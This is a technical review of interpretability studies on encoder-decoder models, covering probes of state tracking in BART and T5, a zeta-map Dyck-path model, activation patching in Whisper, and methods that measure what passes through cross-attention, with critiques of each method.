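Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the encoders of BART and T5 keep track of a situation as a text describes changes to it. They changed the encoder's vectors and observed what the decoder generated.

Li and colleagues used two sets of texts. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player moves between rooms and handles objects such as keys and chests. The researchers trained both models to continue these texts without giving them a formal description of the resulting situation.

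They then froze the encoder and trained a probe to find the final contents of each beaker. The probe starts from $r_b$, the average of the encoder's vectors over the opening description of beaker $b$. For every possible amount $v$ and colour $c$, the same encoder also processes a sentence such as "the second beaker has 2 green", whose average vector is $e_{b,v,c}$. The probe learns a matrix $W$ and a bias $a$, and picks the contents with the highest score:

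$$(\hat{v}, \hat{c}) = \arg\max_{v,c}\; e_{b,v,c} \cdot (W r_b + a)$$

The opening description comes before the instructions, but its vectors can still contain the final contents because the encoder is bidirectional. In TextWorld, the probe averages over all mentions of an object and classifies each fact about it as true, false or unknown. An object counts as correct only if the probe classifies every fact about it correctly, and a complete state only if every fact in it is right.

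| | Alchemy, beakers (%) | Alchemy, complete states (%) | TextWorld, objects and pairs (%) | TextWorld, complete states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 without training on these texts | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

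The probes beat every baseline, and most of the advantage comes from pretraining on ordinary text. But they recover complete states only about half the time in TextWorld and far less often in Alchemy, partly because a complete state requires many correct answers. With seven beakers and independent errors, a probe with 75% accuracy per beaker would recover the complete state only 13% of the time.

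The linear probe also misses information in the vectors. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final Alchemy state from the encoder's output, it got 53.5% of complete states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. The same procedure got none right with a randomly initialized model. A trained decoder is a strong probe, though, and as with Shi and colleagues' parse trees, it may work out part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the vectors.

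On individual beakers, the improvement over random weights is only about 10 points. BART's probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers the instructions left unchanged and 44.6% of those they changed. In every error, it predicted either the original contents or an empty beaker. A probe that could only tell which beakers the instructions had changed, and predicted that those were empty, would make similar errors, so this simpler ability may explain some of the improvement.

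### Where the state is and what happens when it changes

Li and colleagues trained separate probes on single tokens to locate the information in Alchemy. The probes worked best on tokens describing the beaker whose state they were predicting, especially the colour word. On tokens describing another beaker, they barely beat the 32.4% baseline.

In TextWorld the information was much less local. On a subset of the data, a T5 probe got 94.6% of objects right from their own mentions and 93.2% from the mentions of other objects chosen at random. Later mentions were more informative than earlier ones. T5's score for complete states rose from 53.8% to 58.6% when the probe used only the last mention of each object, and fell to 51.5% when it used only the first.

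For the intervention, they used an automatically generated version of Alchemy. They wrote two texts with the same opening description, one ending with an instruction to drain all of beaker 1 and the other all of beaker 2. They encoded both, then replaced the vectors for beaker 2's opening description in the first text with those from the second. If those vectors tell the decoder that beaker 2 is empty, it should now treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions that use either one. The percentages of suitable instructions were:

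| Encoder vectors | Beaker 1 treated as empty, BART / T5 | Beaker 2 treated as empty, BART / T5 | Both, BART / T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 | 20.4 / 37.9 |
| Second text | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 | 16.1 / 29.1 |
| First text with beaker 2 swapped | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 | 57.7 / 75.4 |

This is good evidence that the decoder uses the vectors for the opening description. The swapped version contains no vector for an instruction to drain beaker 2, yet the decoder usually treats that beaker as empty. The two original texts differ in how often the decoder treats beaker 2 as empty, and the swap produces 94% of that difference for T5 and 65% for BART. BART's figure is lower perhaps because its decoder also reads the draining instruction.

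The experiment shows less about what those vectors contain. The swap replaces whole vectors, so it doesn't test the directions that the probe found. It also doesn't distinguish between encoding "beaker 2 is empty" and encoding "the last instruction was about beaker 2". Adding a text that drains only part of beaker 2 would help, because the decoder should still produce instructions that use that beaker if the vectors encode whether it is empty. The experiment also tests only emptiness, not colours or amounts.

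Li and colleagues do not establish whether errors in the models' generated text come from errors in the represented state. A later thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), evaluates language models on Alchemy through their predictions instead of probes and reports contrary results. Adding information about the true state to the training text improved both state prediction and language modelling, which suggests that models trained on ordinary text track the state incompletely.

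### Blocking attention to some encoder vectors

Interventions can also change what the decoder can read. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) did this in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* with a model small enough to inspect in detail. It has one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one attention head in each attention step.

The model's inputs are Dyck words, sequences with equal numbers of up-steps (1) and down-steps (0) in which, counting from the start, the down-steps never outnumber the up-steps. The zeta map is a rule from combinatorics that turns each Dyck word into a Dyck word of the same length. The model learned this map almost perfectly for words with 26 steps. The level at a position is the number of up-steps so far minus the number of down-steps. For the word 110100, the levels are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0.

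A linear probe on the encoder's vectors predicted the level with 84% accuracy. Huang and colleagues give no baseline for this figure, but one can calculate a simple one by counting paths. Over all 742,900 Dyck words of this length, guessing the most common level for each position would be right about 56% of the time. The probe could reach that accuracy from position information alone, so the encoder appears to make levels easier to extract, but by less than the 84% might suggest.

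Huang and colleagues noticed that the decoder gave no cross-attention to up-steps. When they blocked cross-attention to all up-step positions, accuracy barely fell. They take this as evidence that the encoder computes levels and the decoder uses them to select which positions to attend to.

The experiment does show that the decoder can manage without directly reading the encoder's vectors for up-steps. This is a weak test, though, because blocking connections that already carry almost no weight should change very little. It also doesn't show whether the decoder uses levels, because the level information is still available at the down-steps. If a down-step is at position $i$ and is the $d$-th down-step in the word, its level is

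$$\ell_i = i - 2d$$

In 110100, the second down-step is at position 5, so its level is $5 - 4 = 1$. The positions of the down-steps determine all the other steps too, so the decoder still has access to the whole word. For the same reason, and because the block leaves the vectors for down-steps intact, the result can't support the researchers' further claim that the encoder has not stored information about up-steps in those vectors.

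From these patterns, Huang and colleagues developed a new level-based algorithm and proved that it computes the zeta map, apart from a difference in labelling convention. The proof doesn't show that the model follows this algorithm, and they describe the model's own version as "fuzzy". To test whether the model uses levels, a researcher could remove the probe's directions from the down-step vectors. Another test would be to edit one of those vectors to represent a different level and check whether the decoder's attention moves as the algorithm predicts.

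### Patching the encoder and decoder of Whisper

The survey by Palikhe and colleagues lists mechanistic methods only for decoder-only models, but it includes some interventions on encoder-decoder models under other headings, such as masking attention heads in summarisation models. In speech recognition, Glazer and colleagues patched both the encoder and the decoder of Whisper.

They generated 700 recordings in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them. The researchers then mixed in activations from a recording of white noise, one component at a time:

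$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{speech}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{noise}}$$

Patches in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and patches in the decoder restored it in 126. Together they account for 136 cases. If that total counts every recording fixed by at least one patch, then patches in either component worked for 120 recordings, only encoder patches worked for 10, and only decoder patches worked for 6. In Qwen2-Audio, which replaces Whisper's decoder with a language model, encoder patches restored the word in 171 of 251 cases and decoder patches in 147.

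Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains expectations based on context, which can override the sound of a word. This is plausible, and their probes on the last encoder layer distinguish between categories of words, such as fruits and clothing, with 85.6% average accuracy. But the patching may work simply because the spoken word is probably a close second choice in many of these recordings, so almost any disturbance could make Whisper choose it. The researchers also tried every component of the encoder and decoder, which gave them many chances to correct each recording's transcription. Applying the same patches to recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly would show how often noise changes a right word to a wrong one.

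They patched the encoder and decoder separately and report no run that patches both. Their results therefore cover only three of the four conditions the interaction formula needs: no patch, an encoder patch alone, and a decoder patch alone. The 120 recordings that respond to either patch can't replace the fourth condition, because two patches that each restore the spoken word might, when combined, reinforce each other, have no additional effect, or damage the transcript.

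In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues used 102 recordings that tend to make Whisper repeat a word or phrase many times. They replaced decoder activations with those from a clean recording or set them to zero. Changing cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and changing it in layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Changes to self-attention and feed-forward networks had no measurable effect. Changing a single cross-attention head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%.

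If these percentages all refer to the same set of cases, about two thirds of the recordings could be fixed through either layer. Cross-attention probably helps sustain the repetition, since changing self-attention had no effect. The results don't show that the encoder caused the repetition, because the decoder's queries also determine what cross-attention passes on. The transcript may still contain other errors after the repetition stops.

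In the same study, decodable information failed to prevent an error. Linear probes on the decoder perfectly separated speech from other sounds at layers 10 to 28, even though Whisper had written coherent words for the non-speech recordings. But the probes used the decoder's state at the end of the transcript, when it had already received everything it had written, so they may have detected typical invented phrases instead of the absence of speech.

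### When removal damages other information

Linguistic properties overlap, so removing one from a model's states can remove part of another. Nouns and verbs, for example, also differ in meaning and usual position. If a researcher removes the directions that predict parts of speech, the output may get worse because the vectors hold less information about which words they represent.

Elazar and colleagues tested for this by restoring the removed property. They attached a learned 32-number vector for the correct label to each cleaned vector and retrained the output layer. For coarse parts of speech, word accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so that removal must have destroyed other information too. When the word was masked in BERT's input, the procedure removed 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's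 vectors. This left no useful information, and accuracy was 4.67%, the same as with random removal.

Recovery doesn't prove that the removal was precise. Attaching the labels to BERT's original vectors also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points, so the removal may have done some damage even where the score recovered to above 94%. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the model could also use the label to make up for other information that the removal destroyed.

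According to Belinkov's review, Feder and colleagues trained a model in 2021 to lose one property and used a second probe to help it keep others. To use this method, researchers must know which properties to protect. It also changes the model's weights, so the experiment no longer tests the original model alone.

### When the changed state is unnatural

The mixed encoding in the beaker experiment doesn't correspond to any real text, because its vectors for beaker 2 come from a text in which that beaker was drained, but its final instruction drains only beaker 1. BART still treated beaker 1 as empty 86.7% of the time, compared with 96.2% before the swap, so the swap mostly affected its behaviour on beaker 2.

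Gradient edits are riskier because they follow any direction that raises the probe's confidence, including directions in which the states of real sentences hardly vary. The model may ignore such a change or make errors unrelated to the probed property. Zeroed activations and white noise can move a state even further from those the model normally processes.

Researchers can partly control for this by making a random change of the same size and by checking words that the property shouldn't affect. In the actress example, an edit from feminine to masculine should change "heureuse" to "heureux" without changing the word's meaning. It should also have roughly the same effect as swapping in states from a real sentence about an actor. If the edit changes the probe's prediction but only the swap changes the translation, the probe has probably found a direction that the decoder doesn't use.

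Replacing the entire encoder output with that of another sentence avoids unnatural combinations of encoder vectors, because all the vectors come from the same real input. The new output may still conflict with the decoder's prefix. The replacement also changes everything that differs between the two sentences, so it is useful for testing a single property only if the sentences are nearly identical.

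### When later layers compensate

If removal has little effect, another part of the model may have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. In an encoder-decoder model, cross-attention can also compensate. For example, if a researcher removes gender from the decoder's state after layer 2, cross-attention in layer 3 can restore it from the encoder's output. If she removes it from the encoder's output instead, "L'actrice" in the prefix may still supply it.

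If a researcher removes the property from the final decoder layer, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT's final layer, no later layer can recover it. But this test misses any use of the property before the output layer. If the researcher removes the property earlier, they have to repeat the removal after every later cross-attention and self-attention step to prevent recovery, which adds to the risk of damaging other information.

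If removing gender from the encoder's output leaves "heureuse" just as likely, the researcher could train a new probe on the decoder's later states in the altered model to help explain why. If the probe can still decode gender, the prefix has probably supplied it. If it can't, the model may be choosing the feminine form without a general representation of gender, for instance because it has learned that "heureuse" often follows "L'actrice est".

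## Measurements of what passes through cross-attention

In the standard design, source information can enter the decoder only through cross-attention, so researchers have tried to measure it directly. They read the attention weights, block some of them, or divide each prediction into a share from the source and a share from the prefix. Unlike a probe, these methods estimate how much information passes to the decoder and from which input position, but they don't identify which property the information describes.

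### What an attention weight records

A head computes its attention weights from queries and keys, without using the value vectors, which determine what the head passes on.

Suppose a head attends to only two encoder positions, the word "nice" and the end marker. With invented numbers for the vectors that emerge from the value and output matrices, the head adds the following to the decoder's state:

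| Encoder position | Weight | Vector | Weight × vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.2 | (0, 5) | (0, 1.0) | 1.0 |
| end marker | 0.8 | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 |

The end marker has four times the attention weight of "nice", but "nice" changes the state 2.5 times as much, so ranking the two positions by weight alone would put them in the wrong order.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, tested several ways of ranking source words in a German-English Transformer. They used each to align source words with target words and compared the results with reference alignments. In the fifth decoder layer, the alignment error rate was 47.7% for attention weights, 41.4% for the lengths of the weighted vectors (as in the last column above), and 38.8% for their own measure, described below. But they point out that agreement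 with reference alignments doesn't establish that a measure describes the model correctly. A model could use a word that no human would align with the one it is producing.

They also found that attention to the end marker and the final punctuation mark lets information from the prefix through. A head's weights have to sum to one, so it must attend to some position. If that position has a small value vector, the head adds little to the decoder's state, which then consists mostly of what was already there.

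Self-attention in the encoder mixes information from different input words before the decoder receives it, so even a correct ranking of encoder positions does not rank the input words. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that, on average, 41% of an encoder output vector comes from the input token at the same position, and just over 47% in a larger multilingual model. So when the decoder attends to the position of "nice", more than half of what it receives may come from other words.

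An input that contributes a small share of a vector can still be easy to decode from it. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work on an encoder-only model, in which the original token contributed only about 10% of its final vector, but researchers could still identify the token from that vector 93% of the time.

### Reading mentions and omissions from the weights

Attention weights can still be useful for predicting what a model will write. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, used them to check whether T5 and BART mention every item in a structured input. In their main example, the input lists facts about a video game, such as its rating and platforms, and the model has to turn them into a sentence. Their method, SEA-GUIDE, looks for three patterns:

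| Pattern | Decoder layers | Minimum weight |
|---|---|---|
| The model has just copied an item word for word | First layer | 0.9 |
| The model is about to paraphrase an item | Average of the lower half | 0.4 for T5-small, 0.3 for BART-base |
| The model is about to stop and has left an item out | Average of all layers | 0.1 |

In each case, the method takes the highest weight from any head. For example, after writing "What is it about third", T5 gives a very high weight to "third" in the input. Just before writing "distasteful", it attends to the rating "poor". When about to end a sentence that never mentions the platform, it attends to "Xbox".

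The method doesn't change how the model computes anything. It takes the ten candidate sentences that an ordinary beam search produces and picks the one with the fewest apparent errors. These are the percentages of items that T5-small missed, got wrong or repeated:

| Dataset | Beam search (%) | SEA-GUIDE (%) | Hand-written rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Restaurants | 2.85 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
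| Several domains | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The comparison unfairly favors the last column, because the same hand-written rules chose the sentences and counted the errors. SEA-GUIDE comes close to it on the restaurant data without any rules for the domain, so the cross-attention weights contain information about which items the text mentions.

This doesn't mean that a high weight causes a mention. The first pattern appears only after the model has written the word, yet it accounts for much of the reduction in errors. With BART on the video games, this pattern alone lowered the error rate from 2.04% to 0.91%, though with a slightly lower BLEU score. With all three patterns, the error rate was 1.09%. For copied words, then, the weights partly record what a simple text comparison would also find.

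The third pattern also bears on Faille and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder causes some omissions. If the decoder attends to "Xbox" just before it stops, the encoder's output probably still distinguishes that item from the others. Juraska and Walker go further and describe the model as aware of the omission. But the attention weight shows only that a query matched a key, and the two could match without the decoder receiving enough information to name the platform.

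SEA-GUIDE most often fails on yes-or-no items. In one example, the input specifies that a game has a Linux release, but the model writes that it is not available on Linux. SEA-GUIDE misses the error because, for such items, the decoder attends mostly to the item's name and little to "yes" or "no". The method also can't reliably detect repeated items, since the decoder may return to the same input for other reasons. It doesn't cover invented facts, because they have no input position for the decoder to attend to.

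### Masking heads in summarization

Changing the weights gives better evidence of their effect than reading them. Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, did this with BART models trained to summarize news articles. They added a mask to the cross-attention scores of selected heads. It works like the causal mask but blocks all input words that don't belong in the summary, so a masked head can attend only to the important words. (The survey by Palikhe and colleagues lists a second model, PEGASUS, for this method, but Cao and Wang masked only BART and used PEGASUS for comparison.)

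They first took the important words from the reference summary, which amounts to giving the model part of the answer. To measure the effect of a head, they compared two ROUGE scores, which reflect the overlap between a generated summary and the reference:

$$\text{Effect} = r_{\text{oracle mask}} - r_{\text{uniform attention}}$$

The gains were largest in the top decoder layer. When Cao and Wang masked several heads together, masking 15 of the 16 heads in that layer gave the best result. The gain from masking all the heads in a layer differed from the sum of the gains from masking each head separately, so the heads interact in the sense defined earlier.

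The second term in the formula makes the layer comparison hard to interpret. It comes from a model whose head spreads its attention evenly over the whole article, and that model may perform much worse than the ordinary one. A head could therefore get a high score because uniform attention greatly worsens performance, rather than because the mask improves on what the head normally does.

The practical results support this concern. Cao and Wang trained a separate classifier to predict the important words, then searched for the heads where its masks helped most. These were all the heads in layer 1 for CNN/Daily Mail articles and 12 heads in layer 3 for the other two datasets, none of them near the top. This may be because the top heads mostly attend to words that the model is about to copy, so wrongly masking a word there could directly prevent the model from using it. After a mistake in layer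 1, the later layers can still attend to the missing word.

Cao and Wang may be describing the same layer behaviour as SEA-GUIDE, though their findings appear to conflict. Cao and Wang report that the bottom layers attend to important words the model isn't currently generating, whereas Juraska and Walker find in SEA-GUIDE that the first layer attends to the word just written. But Cao and Wang count a word as copied only if the model generates it at that step, so they would class a word from the previous step as one the model isn't currently generating.

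With the predicted masks, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.19 to 45.54 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 53.00 to 53.52 on New York Times articles. On XSum, whose summaries copy less from the article, ROUGE-2 barely moved, from 22.30 to 22.31. The masks helped more when a BART model trained on CNN/Daily Mail summarized New York Times articles. In that setting, masks from a classifier trained on 10,000 Times examples raised ROUGE-1 from 31.11 to 34.98.

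Three judges also compared 50 pairs of summaries and rated the masked version more informative in 36.0% of ratings, less informative in 19.3%, and tied in the rest. For faithfulness to the article, the figures were 10.0% and 7.3%, not a substantial difference. This makes sense because a mask controls which words the heads can attend to, but not what the decoder writes about them. The mask also doesn't fully remove a word from the decoder's input, because the vectors of neighbouring words contain some of the same information.

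These experiments show that cross-attention affects the choice of content. They are more convincing on this point than the masks in the zeta-map study, which blocked connections that already carried almost no weight.

### Heads that link a pronoun to its noun

A head may attend to the right word without affecting the output. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) found such heads in models that translate English into German and French and can use earlier sentences as context. When "it" refers to an object, the German pronoun has to match the grammatical gender of the German noun for that object. The researchers measured how strongly each head linked pronouns to the nouns they refer to, then modified those attention scores to see whether the models chose better pronouns.

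Some heads attended to the relevant words but had no influence on the choice. Others were underused, and the models improved when these heads attended to the link more strongly. Fine-tuning the heads to do so also helped. An attention map alone would therefore have made some heads look important when they make no difference, and would not have revealed others that could help.

Context in the target language had more influence than context in the source. This is to be expected from the task, because the English noun usually gives no clue to its German gender, while the German translation already in the prefix often does. It also limits what the study can show about the link between encoder and decoder, because only the connections from target words to source words pass through cross-attention, while those within one language use self-attention.

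A person's gender would be a better test of cross-attention, since the only clue may be in the source. In the actress example, a researcher could use the neutral prefix "L'artiste est", change how strongly one cross-attention head attends to "actress", and measure the probability of "heureuse". Repeating this for every head would show which heads can pass on the clue.

### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

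Cross-attention weights don't show how much the decoder relies on the source overall, because in the standard design they sum to one even if the prefix determines the next word. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation. In this method, Voita, Sennrich and Titov start from the score of the word that the model ranks first and pass it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ adds to unit $j$, and we ignore bias terms, the share that passes back is

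$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\, \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})}$$

For example, a unit with relevance 1 that receives 3 from one input and 1 from another passes back 0.75 and 0.25. Since every unit hands on exactly what it received, the total stays the same. At each decoder layer, some of the relevance leaves through cross-attention and continues down through the encoder. Scaled so that the total is 1, the shares of all source and prefix tokens satisfy

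$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The division isn't exact for attention or layer normalization, where the method has to use a linear approximation.

The researchers trained a Transformer on a million English-French sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation progressed and dropped especially sharply at the end marker. They attribute the general decline to the growing prefix, which reduces uncertainty about which source words to use but gives the model more text to continue fluently.

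The source's share would fall somewhat as the prefix grows even if every token had the same influence. With 20 source tokens, it would be $20/21$, or 95%, at the second target token, when the prefix has one token. At the 23rd it would be $20/42$, or 48%. The falling curve alone is weak evidence that the model changes how it uses the source. The sudden drop at the end marker is better evidence, because one extra prefix token can't explain it.

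The researchers also used the method to study hallucination, which in translation means fluent output unrelated to the source. When they replaced the prefix with part of an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every position, even after a single wrong token. They conclude that the model tends to slip into hallucination.

They then compared training methods. With teacher forcing, the model never learns to deal with its own mistakes. Minimum risk training instead scores whole translations the model generates. When given random prefixes, the model trained with minimum risk training relied on the source most, and an earlier study had found that such training reduces hallucinations. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the source's share, while doing the same to the source words lowered it. One would expect these changes if the measure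 works.

But the experiment measured relevance, not how often the output was unrelated to the source. A low source share might cause hallucination, or it might result from a prefix that no longer corresponds to anything in the source. Models trained on more sentence pairs, up to 30 million, generally had a higher source share.

### Following the vectors layer by layer

Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI+, divides individual predictions in a different way. The state after cross-attention is a sum of one weighted vector for each encoder position and the residual, the state that was there before. If $y$ is the sum and $u_j$ one of its parts, the contribution of that part is

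$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - u_j \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - u_k \rVert_1)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part counts for more if removing it brings the sum closer to zero.

If the residual in the two-token example is (2, 0) and we ignore layer normalization, $y$ is (2.4, 1.0). The contributions are then $1.0/3.4$, or 29%, for "nice", 12% for the end marker and 59% for the residual. Above the first decoder layer, the residual also contains source information, so the method traces that information back by multiplying the contributions along every path and adding up the results. It does the same through the encoder. If 41% of the vector at "nice" comes from the word itself, that word's contribution is $0.41 \times 0.29$, or about 12%.

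The calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks and can miss parts of the sum that work against the rest. If the end marker's weighted vector were (−0.4, 0), it would change the state by as much as before, but its contribution would be zero. Relevance propagation has a similar limitation because Voita, Sennrich and Titov count only positive contributions. Both methods could therefore underestimate the contribution of source information that counteracts a wrong expectation from the prefix.

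The two methods seem to give conflicting results for the end marker of the source sentence. Ferrando and colleagues treat it as uninformative, while relevance propagation assigns it more influence than any other source token. Differences between the models may explain part of this, as may the way relevance was calculated. Voita, Sennrich and Titov first divided each token's relevance by the total for the source at that step. If the source has little influence at some step, the end marker can still score high by receiving most of that small amount.

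### Cross-attention in immune-receptor models

Many tools for explaining Transformers assume self-attention, where the same tokens provide the queries and the keys. The attention matrix is then square, so researchers can multiply the matrices of successive layers to trace information back to the input. In cross-attention, the rows stand for decoder tokens and the columns for encoder tokens, so the matrix usually isn't square. It also doesn't directly give an importance score for the decoder tokens, which supply the queries.

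In a 2025 study of immune receptors, Li and colleagues developed QCAI, a method for this case. They applied it mainly to TULIP, an encoder-decoder model that predicts whether a T cell's receptor will bind to a peptide, a short fragment of a protein. The peptide supplies the queries, and two loops of the receptor supply the keys and values.

QCAI multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads. A pair of tokens scores highly only if its weight is large and changing that weight would affect the prediction. For the receptor, QCAI takes the highest score in each column. For the peptide, it uses a pseudoinverse, an approximate form of division, to remove the keys from the product of queries and keys. It also computes a gradient score for the queries and keys themselves and keeps the higher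 score.

Some of these steps are questionable. The formula adds an identity matrix for the residual connection, as methods for self-attention do. But in cross-attention, the residual connects each decoder token to itself, not to the encoder token at the same position. The pseudoinverse can recover the full queries only if there are at least as many keys as dimensions, which is unlikely for such short receptor loops.

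To test QCAI, Li and colleagues collected 274 crystal structures of receptors bound to peptides and measured which amino acids were close together. QCAI's scores separated close from distant ones with an area under the curve of 0.55 for each receptor loop and 0.60 for the peptide, where guessing gives 0.5. QCAI did better than the seven other methods tested, but not well enough to locate contacts reliably. On another measure, about 79% of the highest-scoring quarter of amino acids in each loop were also among the closest quarter. The best competing methods reached 69% and 73%. A useful comparison would be a rule that always picks the middle of the loop.

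Li and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring amino acids with padding and measured how much the prediction changed. For one receptor loop, QCAI produced the largest change in log-odds but the smallest average drop in the model's confidence of the eight methods. For the other loop and the peptide, QCAI did best on both measures. The comparison gives QCAI an advantage, because the competing methods based on attention matrices could use only the self-attention layers.

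The padding test comes closer to measuring what the model uses than a comparison with crystal structures does. Crystal structures show which amino acids are in contact, but the model may base its prediction on others, in which case a correct explanation of the model would score badly against the structures.

### From the amount to the property

None of these measurements would distinguish a source vector that passes on gender from one that passes on tense. In the actress example, ALTI+ might assign "actress" the same share as "actor" in a matching sentence, even though the two vectors lead to different French adjectives. Relevance propagation divides the score of "heureuse", but much of that score may reflect the meaning "happy", which "heureux" shares.

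A researcher could combine the two approaches by training a probe on the output of cross-attention before the model adds it to the residual. That vector contains only what the encoder supplies at the current step, although the prefix still affects the attention weights. If the probe can decode gender from the vector, the researcher could then replace the vector with its counterpart from the sentence about an actor, leave the residual unchanged, and check whether "heureux" becomes more likely.
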